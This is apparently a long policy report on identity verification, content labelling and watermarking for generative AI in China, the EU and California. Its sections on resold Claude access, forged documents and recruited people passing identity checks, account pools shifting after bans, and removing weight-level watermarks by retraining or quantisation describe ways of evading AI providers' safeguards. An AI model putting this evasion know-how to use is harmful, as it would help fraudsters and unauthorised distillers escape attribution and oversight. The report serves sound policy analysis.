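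Critics are more worried about what the service could become. The bureau counts 25 laws and policy documents that now mention it, and WeChat, Weibo, Taobao and Douyin all accept it. The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* translates an essay by Zhao Hong, a law professor at Peking University, who argued that heavy official promotion could turn a voluntary certificate into a licence to use the internet. Yu Rui of the ministry's First Research Institute replied that people could still browse without a certificate, and that using one would only mean giving their details to fewer companies.

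Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, doubted that the service could protect details that people had already given to hundreds of sites. China Media Project, which reports her criticism, adds that officials could cut someone off from the internet by blocking their number. For now, a blocked user could still log in with a phone number, so this would work only if other ways of logging in disappeared. Public debate was also restricted. Weibo suspended Lao's account, and Zhao's essay disappeared from the Chinese internet while the translators were still editing it.

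From 1 March 2027, the Provisions on the Interoperability and Mutual Recognition of Distributed Digital Identity will extend the idea. The police will verify applicants, who will then receive an identifier on a state-authorised blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The rules encourage people to use the identifier for logins, tax, transport, digital currency and AI agents. They forbid the companies that provide the identity service, but not the state, from linking the identifier to a user's other accounts without need or using identity checks to build marketing profiles. In *China* (2026), published on 4 December, Chinese Human Rights Defenders objects that the rules make identifiers permanent and set up no independent oversight.

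### What the leaks show

Defenders of the Chinese service are right that private companies leak personal data. China Media Project reports that hackers took the details of more than 500 million people through Weibo in 2020. But a hacker also broke into a Shanghai police database in 2022 and offered to sell what they said were records on a billion people. A central service leaves fewer places where names can leak, but makes a leak from the service itself much worse. Yu's colleagues answer that the service relies on a population database the state already has.

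Outsourcing creates a different problem, because users may not be able to tell which company lost their data, as happened with the chat platform Discord in 2025. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) states that someone broke into a contractor's systems and may have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord named the contractor as 5CA, which denied that its systems were involved or that it had handled Discord users' identity documents.

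The photos came from users who had appealed a decision about their age and sent documents for customer support staff to review. Some of Anthropic's flagged users are in a similar position, since they appeal by sending a document. Data from appeals is also hard to delete quickly, because a person has to look at the evidence and may need to look again. Still, the breach is good evidence for checking few people. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the same break-in could have been thousands of times larger if Discord had asked all of them for a document.

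Another leak shows why a promise to delete records isn't enough. In July 2025 hackers took about 72,000 images from Tea, an American app where women warn each other about men they have dated. About 13,000 were selfies and identity photos that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea had told users it would delete these photos, but it kept older ones, it said, to meet law-enforcement requirements on cyberbullying.

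### The trouble with Persona

Persona checks documents for Anthropic, OpenAI and LinkedIn, among others, so a serious leak there could expose users of many services at once. In February, Gioino (2026) reported in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that researchers had found nearly 2,500 Persona files open on a server authorised for US government work. The files contained the code behind Persona's web pages. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that every user's device already receives that code, and he did not consider the exposure a major vulnerability.

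The code showed that Persona offers 269 kinds of check, including comparing a face with watchlists and searching for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage. Song replied that these are options and that customers don't need them all. That is probably true, but a user who uploads a passport to prove their age can't see which options the customer has bought.

Discord tried Persona for less than a month. In its general announcement, Discord promised that contractors would delete documents quickly, usually straight after confirming the user's age, while a help page for British users said Persona might keep them for up to seven days. Song said Persona had deleted the data immediately. These statements are consistent if seven days was only a maximum, but users couldn't check how long Persona had kept their data.

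Many users also object to Persona because Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, has invested in it. Persona has said that Thiel has no role in its operations, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. How long Persona keeps a document and who can open it matter more for a user's privacy than who owns shares in the company.

Illinois requires companies to destroy face templates once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The Next Web reports penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Most American states have no law as strict.

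### People without the right document

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. Refugees find it especially hard to get or keep the right papers.

Even people with documents may have the wrong kind. Anthropic's check does not accept digital identity cards or photocopies, so someone whose only valid identification is on their phone would fail. The Chinese online service lists permanent residents' cards but not ordinary foreign passports, though it ends with an open-ended reference to other documents. The Korean court raised the same objection in 2012 about foreigners without a resident registration number.

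### Designs that reveal less

Cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to prove something about a person without naming them. The designs below separate users' names from their prompts at different points.

| Design | What the AI provider receives | Who could still use the design to link a name to a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Document check by a contractor | A name, or access to one | The provider and contractor, and police who ask them |
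| China's online identity service | The result of a check and a number | The ministry, with the provider's logs |
| Personhood credential | A pseudonym for that service only | Nobody, if it works as designed |
| EU wallet with signed hashes | "Over 18" | The issuer and the provider together |
| EU wallet with a zero-knowledge proof | Proof of being over 18 | Nobody, unless the check for cancelled credentials gives the user away |
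| Identity in escrow | An encrypted name | Enough key holders acting together, with the provider |

### Personhood credentials

The proposal from Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, would let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing anything else about themselves. An issuer, such as a tax office, first checks that the applicant exists and hasn't already received a credential from it. The person then keeps the credential on their phone.

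When the person opens an account with, say, a voice-cloning service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential without showing it. The phone also sends a pseudonym. One way to make the pseudonym is to put a secret number and the service's name through a function that nobody can reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at the same service, so a banned user can't just open another account. The person gets a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link them, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

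With such a credential, the cloning company could shut out the person who faked the finance chief without learning who it was, but the police would get no name from it. Adler and colleagues accept this limit when they discuss harm done by AI agents. The credential would still help prevent repeat abuse, which matters a lot to providers.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. A fraudster could then collect one credential from each and open a handful of accounts instead of thousands. People might also sell or lend their credentials, and a government that issued them might force services to turn over their records.

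The credential also can't hide identifying information that users give the service in other ways. A user who pays by card has given the provider a name. Since the pseudonym links all of one person's prompts at a service, pasting a CV into one prompt would identify who wrote the others. Adler and colleagues set out what a system must achieve and leave comparing designs to later research, so nobody yet knows how well one would work with hundreds of millions of users and a market in borrowed credentials.

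### The EU wallet

Every EU country has to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that an issuer signs a digital document, the user keeps it in an app, and a website requests particular facts from it, which the user can agree or refuse to share.

*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) analyses the early design, which uses hashes like the one in a C2PA record. The issuer combines each fact about the user, such as the name, the birth date or "over 18: yes", with its own long random number and hashes the result. It then signs the list of hashes. To prove their age, the user reveals only "over 18: yes" and its random number. The website computes the hash again and checks that it is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, a website could hash all of the roughly 36,500 birth dates in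 a century and see which one matched.

If a user shows the same signed list to two websites, the sites can tell from the list itself that they have the same visitor. Wallets can avoid this by collecting a batch of lists with fresh random numbers and using each one once. But the issuer made all the lists, so a website that passed one back to the issuer could learn whose it was. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) mentions another concern, that batches may make it hard to stop people from sharing credentials.

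With a zero-knowledge proof, the wallet would show that the issuer had signed a document saying "over 18" without showing the signature, so the issuer would have nothing to recognise. The website would still have to check that the credential hadn't been cancelled. *ShadowPath* (2026) points out that if this check reveals the credential's place on a list, websites can use it to link visits. It proposes that the wallet check the list and prove the result to the website. EU law requires wallets to make such unlinkable proofs possible where a service doesn't need to identify the user, but it isn't yet clear whether the apps that countries release will do so.

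A wallet of this kind would be much better than a passport scan for an AI company facing a law like the GUARD Act. But it wouldn't satisfy a real-name rule, and the police couldn't use it to trace the fraudster.

### Names that only a court can release

Identity escrow is meant to keep users traceable while hiding their names from everyone in ordinary use. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya first proposed adding it to anonymous credentials, according to *Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (2019).

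A voice-cloning service could use it by having an outside body check each user's passport, encrypt the name and delete its own copy. The service would store the encrypted name beside the account. If the police traced the finance chief's clip to an account, they would ask a court for an order, and whoever holds the key would decrypt only that user's name.

Users' anonymity then depends on whoever holds the key. *A Revised Classification of Anonymity* (2012) calls this kind of anonymity conditional, because the identity manager can reveal a name whenever it finds a good enough reason. The usual remedy is to split the key. *VeilAudit* (2025), a design for blockchains, gives the pieces to a committee and requires a set number of members to agree before the key can be used.

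A secret number can be split among several holders by making it the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. A court, a data protection authority and a bar association each receive a different point elsewhere on the line. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point cross the axis at every possible height. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret. If three holders must agree, the line is replaced by a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use the same idea with very large whole numbers, and can decrypt a name without ever putting the key back together.

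Splitting the ability to identify users among several holders protects users only if the holders are independent of one another. In a country where one party controls the court, the regulator and the bar association, that party could identify users by itself. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that China has built a version of this design for AI agents as national infrastructure, in which the knowledge of who owns an agent is split up and only an authorised tracer can get the name. A Chinese user would probably care most about who authorises the tracer.

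Escrow can also fail in the same ways as other tracing methods, for example when identifiers are stripped or logs are deleted. Most of the research covers digital cash, blockchains and credentials, so its performance on consumer AI services is unproven. It is also unproven whether key holders would refuse a poorly justified request from the police.

### Hiding the prompt from the provider

A provider that can't read prompts can't leak them or hand them over. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a model inside hardware that keeps even the provider out. User data can leave only after the system has logged what is leaving, who will receive it and why. The user can read this log, and nobody can secretly change it. In a test of AI agents, the logging slowed tasks by about 0.5%.

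The provider may still know who the user is and can write rules that send suspicious prompts to its safety staff, but the user would learn of any disclosure from the log. The police might not want a suspect to know. The protection also depends on the chip maker's security and on outsiders checking the software that runs inside.

### When labels give people away

A label avoids all these records only if it leaves out the details that identify people. In December 2012 John McAfee, the antivirus pioneer, was hiding from the Belize police when the magazine Vice published a photograph of him. The file still contained the phone's GPS coordinates, which showed that he was in Guatemala. A signed provenance record could reveal a person's location in the same way, and the signature would also prove that nobody had altered the place or the time.

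A device's signature can identify someone, though it is less obviously personal than a name or a location. If a camera signs every picture with the same key, anyone can group the pictures it took. Someone who films police violence anonymously but posts holiday photographs under their own name could then be identified by the matching signatures. Google designed its Pixel 10 phones to use a separate certificate for each picture, much as the EU wallet uses each signed list once. California's ban on showing personal information covers only the public detection tool, so someone could still use other software to read whatever the maker's device had written in the file.

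## Foreign services and borrowed accounts

Identity records and providers' labels both depend on the provider following the law that requires them. The person who cloned the finance chief's voice could have used a service in another country, in which case the police might find no record or need another government's help to get one. The person could also have used a local service through an account in someone else's name, and the record would then identify the wrong person.

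Borrowing an account doesn't affect labelling, because the provider marks its output the same way whoever holds the account. A foreign service is a bigger problem, since it may add no mark, or one that local platforms don't read. Under a consent rule, the provider's help is also lost when the maker uses a foreign service, but the depicted person can still ask the platform to take the copy down.

### American models in China

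Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies more than half owned by firms based there. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, nevertheless describes a busy and fairly open trade in access. Resellers known as transfer stations pass customers' requests to Claude through their own accounts, some charging a tenth of the official price. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, probably because Chinese demand was routed through it.

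Resellers that haven't filed their services with the regulator are breaking Chinese law. But Qian writes that the government isn't especially keen to keep developers away from American models, and that small resellers mostly escape punishment.

When a customer buys access through a reseller, Anthropic sees the reseller's account and internet address, while the reseller handles the customer's prompts and takes payment through WeChat or Alipay. Chinese police who obtained a reseller's records could therefore learn more about the customer than Anthropic could. Some Chinese developers say that resellers make their real profit by selling these records, though nobody has established how common such sales are.

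Customers of services that resell AI access can't be sure which model they are using. Researchers at Germany's CISPA centre, whom Qian cites, audited 17 of these services and found that substituting one model for another was widespread. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test on which the real model scored about 84%. A customer who honestly declares which model wrote a text could therefore be wrong.

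Anthropic's document and selfie checks have not closed the market. Suppliers forge documents or recruit people in low-income countries to pass the checks, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Qian warns that criminals can later reuse those people's faces to open fraudulent financial accounts. A stricter check could make things worse for the recruits, because if someone used the account to cause harm, the police would find a genuine document and matching selfie from a person who had never typed a prompt.

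### False accounts by the thousand

The most detailed disclosures about false accounts concern distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with other customers' requests.

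Uren reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, which is plausible for an office worker, so a provider that checked accounts one by one might notice nothing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

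Other American companies have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not ended it. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the company tracked over 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning. Google said private companies and researchers around the world were behind the extraction attempts it blocked in 2025.

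These companies have a commercial interest in the accusation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributes the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance and says distillation is common across the industry. But the US government supports the companies' account. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese firms and warn that the resale market undermines traceability.

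Anthropic could not rely on the details given for the accounts to identify the labs behind the distillation, so it compared internet addresses, payment patterns and technical data about the requests, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. This worked because the labs sent enormous numbers of similar requests, a pattern that someone who clones one voice once does not leave.

The US agencies recommend three immediate steps: better detection, subtly altered answers for suspected distillers, and more intelligence sharing. None is an identity check. Anthropic, however, now asks users for identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't provide it.

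Borrowed access has also helped people deceive the public. Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as human, and most of the studio's accounts were affiliated with reseller networks. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. In another case, hackers used an access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks, so a register of customers would have named the victim rather than the hackers.

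### Nudify services

People in Europe and America also use services that their own regulators struggle to control. The clearest example is nudify services, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make such images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the ceiling for breaking the labelling rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that removing such content afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough".

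Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. One morning is too early to judge the ban, but enforcement may be slow. In June, Soares (2026) reported that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce it.

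The sites seem to rely mainly on users ticking a box saying they have consent, which is roughly what Article 14 requires of Chinese providers. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None refused it because of its content, and eight began undressing the figure without payment.

The picture showed no real person, so the test harmed no one, but it also can't prove a breach. A site could claim that it would have refused a real photograph, though it is hard to see how its software would distinguish the two. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process pictures or legal protection for tests on real photographs donated for the purpose.

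A regulator can make a site withdraw from its country, as a British case shows. Ofcom (2025), the British communications regulator, fined the company behind Undress.cc £50,000 for lacking age checks, plus £5,000 for failing to answer an information request. The company had blocked British internet addresses soon after the investigation opened, and Ofcom took this into account when setting the fine. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* confirmed that the site was not accessible from a British address. But people elsewhere could still use the tool, as could anyone in Britain whose connection appeared to come from abroad.

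Regulators have more influence over the large companies that these services depend on. The Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep nudify apps off their services. San Francisco's attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). American authorities have also seized sites that host deepfakes, according to The Next Web, and Britain plans a ban of its own by the end of the year.

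In an earlier sample of ten leading nudify sites, Indicator found that five used the infrastructure company Cloudflare and six let people log in with a Google account. Those logins could help investigators identify a site's users even if they can't find its operator, because Google may hold a record of who logged in.

### How far each law reaches

| Rule | When it covers a foreign service | Whom officials can press | What gets past it |
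|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | When someone offers the system in the EU, or uses its output there | Providers with European business | Services with nothing in Europe to lose |
| China's AI rules | When the service is offered to people in China | Network operators, app stores and platforms | Resold access |
| US export controls | When American technology goes to a foreign person | The American supplier | Borrowed accounts, and foreign tools used by Americans |

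The EU's rule reaches furthest on paper. Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. If lenders in Frankfurt heard the cloned clip, a regulator could argue that Article 50 applied to a cloning company on another continent. The company might reply that it never targeted Europe, since the Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use there. Even if the regulator won, a small company with no European assets could ignore the fine.

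China relies less on foreign companies' cooperation. Article 20 of its 2023 generative AI measures has the CAC direct other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. App stores' checks on AI apps are a second barrier. However, blocking cuts off essay writers as well as fraudsters, and many people who want to get around it buy access from resellers.

American export controls regulate the supplier, so they can keep foreigners from using an American model but can't keep Americans from using a foreign one. Uren thinks the June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably would have stopped distillation, but only because they took the models away from everyone. Washington could also punish foreign companies directly, but Uren notes that the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist because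 it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### Labelling on arrival

A platform can check a file made by anyone, anywhere, without help from the foreign provider, as long as the file already carries a mark. The platform can't register the maker, because only the service that made the file could have asked for a name at the time. It can identify the person who posted the file, but that person may have received it from a friend.

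This advantage depends on the platform recognising the mark. In the September 2026 tests, international platforms left most uploads with China's AIGC string unlabelled, so viewers may see no label even when the foreign mark arrives intact.

The advantage shrinks much further when the file has no mark. To apply the "suspected" label from the Chinese central government's measures, a platform must then rely on detection software. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 uploaded clips are unmarked fakes, and that a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of genuine clips. It would flag 80 fakes and 198 genuine recordings, so about 71% of its warnings would be wrong. These figures are invented, but false alarms can outnumber correct warnings whenever fakes are a small share of uploads. A platform could reduce false alarms by making the detector more cautious, but it would then miss more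 fakes.

So a platform can still make a rough guess about unmarked foreign content. No comparable guess would give the police the maker's name.

### The finance chief's clip, made abroad

Suppose the fraudster clones the finance chief's voice on a small foreign service that adds no marks and keeps no logs.

Under China's rules, if a fraudster uses a foreign cloning service, the police cannot trace the cloning account. They can still trace the posting account if the clip appears on a Chinese platform, as they did with the invented train crash in Gansu. Tracing the posting account may also fail if the fraudster posts on a foreign platform or borrows a Chinese account.

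Checking identity only for risky access gives the police no record of who the fraudster is, because the fraudster never deals with a provider that makes the check. Where the law covers voices, a consent rule still gives the finance chief grounds to demand removal, but the finance chief must find someone to sue to claim damages.

Under the EU's rules, the foreign service may be breaking the law by leaving out the mark, and a professional fraudster is certainly breaking it by leaving out the disclosure. But a lender still gets no warning, and California's platforms can't provide one because the clip has no provenance data for them to show.

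If a foreign service wants Western customers and marks its output for them, a platform could read the mark and warn lenders almost as well as if the service were local, without any treaty or court order. The police would still need the foreign company to have recorded the customer's name and to be willing, or compelled, to hand it over.

### Measuring what moves abroad

Investigators would have to count harmful content by the service that made it, before and after a new check, to find out how much abuse the check drives abroad. Suppose harmful clips from local services fall from 1,000 a month to 400, while those from foreign services rise from 200 to 500. Foreign services have then replaced 300 of the 600 lost clips, so half of that abuse has moved abroad and half has stopped. The same counts from a country that introduced no check would show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

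Web traffic is easier to collect. Mantzarlis's October figures give a baseline for the EU's nudify ban, and researchers could later compare visits from the EU with visits from elsewhere. If EU visits fell while visits from small countries that host many VPN servers rose sharply, users would probably be hiding their location. Ofcom has seen significant traffic increases at some pornography sites since Britain's age checks began, and has made such sites a priority for investigation. This is a sign of displacement, but Ofcom's announcement gives no figures, and visits to a site don't show how many images people made there.

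The price of resold accounts would be another useful measure, because a check that is hard to pass should raise it. Qian still found access to Claude at a tenth of the official price in May, a month after Anthropic started its document checks. That is only weak evidence that the checks failed, since few users faced them and resellers can subsidise prices by selling logs or substituting cheaper models.

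Providers could produce the most direct figures by reporting, after they ban a group of accounts or lose them at an identity check, how much of the same activity returns within a month under other names. Anthropic evidently recognised Alibaba's traffic when it moved to the second pool, so Anthropic can already do this for large campaigns. For a single cloned voice, a provider would have to recognise a new upload with the same recording or target, and it could not detect someone who had moved to a competitor abroad.

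## Models that anyone can download

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model no longer depends on any company, whereas a fraudster who uses a foreign voice-cloning service still depends on one that could add a mark or keep a log.

### On the fraudster's own computer

A free voice-cloning package contains a large file of parameters, usually called weights, and a small amount of code that loads the weights, turns a script into speech and saves the recording. If the fraudster runs the package at home, the finance chief's half-minute of speech and the script about the loan stay on that computer. Nobody can ask for a name or filter the request, and the only log is on the fraudster's computer, which the police haven't found yet.

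Any mark therefore has to come from the package, usually from its code. Resemble AI, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, has published a free voice-cloning model called Chatterbox, whose code adds a watermark to each recording after the model has produced the speech. People who use the package unchanged will mark their clips without noticing, but anyone can delete that step and get the same speech. This probably helps explain why the 2025 audit of image generators so often found no watermark in small apps built on other companies' models.

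Signed metadata has another weakness on a home computer. A signature is good evidence only if the signing key is secret, but software that signs files on the user's machine needs a key there. A capable user could copy that key and sign anything. Because of this problem, the European Commission's code relaxes its rule on keeping keys confidential when the system runs locally.

### Watermarks inside the weights

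Some developers instead alter the weights so that the model's ordinary output carries the watermark, which leaves no separate step to delete.

Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a component called a decoder turns into pixels. In 2023 researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published Stable Signature, a method that retrains the decoder slightly so that every picture it produces contains a hidden string of bits. Users can't skip the decoder, because they need it to get a picture. But a 2024 paper by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, *Stable Signature is Unstable*, showed that a user could remove the mark by retraining the decoder again, with little damage to the pictures.

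Text is harder to mark. A hosted chatbot can add a watermark by using a secret key to favour some words slightly over others as it writes. As *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains, people who download a model choose their own software for picking words, so the watermark has to be in the weights. A developer could add it as a fixed adjustment in the model's last layer, but many open models have no such adjustments, so an added one is easy to find and delete.

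GaussMark, a newer method, spreads the signal thinly over many weights:

1. The developer draws a long list of secret random numbers, ξ, adds them to some of the weights and publishes the altered model.
2. To test a text, the developer runs the original model and calculates the gradient, *g*, which shows how each weight would have to change to make that text more likely.
3. The developer checks whether *g* points in the same direction as ξ, using the score *T* = (ξ · *g*) / (σ‖*g*‖), where σ is the typical size of the secret numbers.

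For text unrelated to the altered model, *T* follows a standard bell curve, so it exceeds 2.33 only about 1% of the time. Text from the altered model tends to score higher because the secret numbers influenced the model's choice of words. *MarkTune* (2025) strengthens this signal by retraining the model to produce high-scoring text while penalising drift from a high-quality reference. It performed nearly as well as watermarks added by a hosted service, and its mark held up well against rewording and changes to the weights.

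Other tests are less encouraging. *OpenMarkX* set its detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text, then continued training the marked model. The detector caught 70% of the model's text after 300 training steps and 37% after 1,500. The best rival methods caught 48% and 23%. Results from a detector that misses most of the model's text and wrongly flags one unmarked text in twenty would be poor evidence in court.

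People also weaken these watermarks without meaning to. *OpenStamp* (2026) tests two common changes: training on examples of instructions and answers, and quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. It cites an earlier finding that after instruction training the mark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, which are what most people want from a chatbot. Quantisation lets many models fit on an ordinary laptop. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

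*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an August 2026 survey, reports that quantisation, further training, merging two models and pruning (deleting less useful weights) can each make current watermarks undetectable. Users often make several of these changes in a row, and no standard test covers the combinations, so *MarkTune*'s good results are hard to compare with the weaker ones in *OpenMarkX*.

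A watermark in the weights would still be useful where people run a model with few changes, including in small apps whose makers don't add a mark themselves. It would do much less against someone determined to remove it. Even an intact watermark shows only which model produced the clip, and many thousands of people may have the same model.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its rules, but not from the labelling duties in Article 50. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that providers and deployers of open-source AI systems must comply. Developers who publish only components, such as a model that isn't a complete system, have no duties under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to build in marks where this is proportionate and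 feasible.

The distinction gives developers an incentive to publish weights without a ready-to-use program. A developer who publishes both may have to make sure that the program marks its output, while one who publishes only the weights probably doesn't, even though a skilled user can do much the same with either.

A company that builds an app on open weights and offers it in the EU under its own name is a provider, so it must mark the app's output. It may rely on a watermark the model's developer built in, but it stays responsible if that watermark isn't good enough. A fraudster at home could be a deployer, and perhaps also the provider of a home-made system, and would then have to watermark the forgery.

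The Code of Practice requires little more of open-model developers. According to Orrick, the first draft suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in the weights during training. In the final version, the European Commission only encourages model-level watermarking. Signatories must normally prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but for models under open-source licences, a note in the documentation is enough.

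Developers of the largest models may face more pressure from another part of the Act. The European Commission suggests that marking at model level could be one of their measures to reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, but this isn't a firm requirement to watermark them.

### California's licences and hosting sites

California's AI Transparency Act tries to preserve hidden marks through licence terms. In the version that took effect on 2 August 2026, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires a provider that licenses its system to make licensees keep the system's ability to add these marks. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

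This works for a company that licenses its model to twenty business customers, but it is hard to reconcile with open-source licences, which anyone can accept without giving a name. These licences are also meant to be irrevocable, so the code-hosting site GitHub joined the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in asking for changes.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, replied that the law was good on balance and that the companies disliked the work it would require. It said people using proprietary AI need exactly the information the law demands. The charity's Bradley Kuhn also argued that the models in dispute aren't really free software, so the alleged conflict with free-software licences doesn't arise.

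By August, SB 1000, the bill that rewrote the Act on 30 September, had answered part of the companies' objection. According to *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a developer's analysis of the August text, a provider would have 72 hours to end a licensee's authorisation, but only if the licensee was "identifiable", and would have no duty to monitor what licensees did. A developer who let people download weights anonymously would therefore have almost nobody to cut off. That text also required a licensee who lost authorisation to stop passing on copies, but this is difficult to enforce against people who already have the file.

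From 1 January 2027, AB 853 will also bar sites that host generative AI systems from "knowingly" making available a system that doesn't add the required hidden marks. The law defines a hosting site as one that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, whether or not anyone pays. The definition has no minimum size, so it could include a university's server as well as Hugging Face. The Act's $5,000 penalty covers these sites too, but they aren't named in the rule that counts each day as a separate violation.

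This duty will reach many more models than originally planned, because SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users. A hobbyist who adapts an image model and posts it online may now be a provider. In its analysis, the developer expects hosting sites to respond with crude filters, or to block Californians, instead of examining each model. The sites may also decide it is safer to know as little as possible about what they host.

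The August text required hidden marks only as far as technically feasible, but the marks had to be extraordinarily difficult to remove. Nobody can yet make such a mark for a model that the user controls. A court could conclude either that open models are largely exempt or that publishing them breaks the law, and *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* finds that the text doesn't settle which. Models that produce only text are unaffected, because the Act covers only images, sound and video.

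### China regulates the service and the post

China's labelling standard applies to service providers. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates its definition of a provider as an organisation or individual that offers AI generation services to the public, including through programming interfaces. A company that turns somebody else's open model into an app fits that definition. It must add the labels and, under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, verify its users, just as it would if it had built the model itself.

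Publishing weights alone doesn't clearly fit the definition. The 2023 generative AI measures also exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering a service to the public in China. A developer who publishes a face-editing model might still count as a "technical supporter" under the Deep Synthesis Provisions and have to prompt users about consent, but this duty is much less demanding than labelling. Since the standard doesn't require watermarks, Chinese developers have no general duty to build them into their weights.

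The Chinese rules apply when someone posts content made with a model they run themselves, because the duties on users and platforms at that stage don't depend on who ran the model.

| Who | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes only the weights | Encouragement to build in marks | Probably a duty to add hidden marks to images, sound and video, if feasible | No clear labelling duty |
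| Offers an app built on open weights | Must mark output | Must add hidden marks to images, sound and video | Must label output and verify users |
| Hosts other people's models | No Article 50 duty for hosting alone | From 1 January 2027, may not knowingly offer systems that add no marks | No specific labelling duty |
| Runs a model at home and posts the result | Must disclose deepfakes if acting professionally | No labelling duty | Must declare AI content |

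### Asking for a name somewhere else

If nobody can register the person who runs a model, the remaining option is to register people earlier, when they get the file or the computer to run it on.

Some developers already restrict downloads. On Hugging Face, a developer can require users to log in, share their contact details and accept terms, and can approve each request by hand. Meta set a stricter rule for its first LLaMA language model in February 2023, requiring researchers to apply for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could copy them.

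This kind of register is especially weak for small models, because a file of a few gigabytes fits on a memory stick and many open licences expressly allow people to share copies. Even a complete register would give the police only a list of everyone who has the model. If 100,000 people had downloaded it, the police couldn't tell from the finance chief's clip which of them had made it.

A developer could build a different watermark into each person's copy, so that a clip could be traced to one download. Stable Signature was designed with this use in mind. The developer would have to prepare a separate version for every user, and anyone who retrained the model or borrowed a friend's copy would still avoid being identified. If the copy was borrowed, the police might question the friend.

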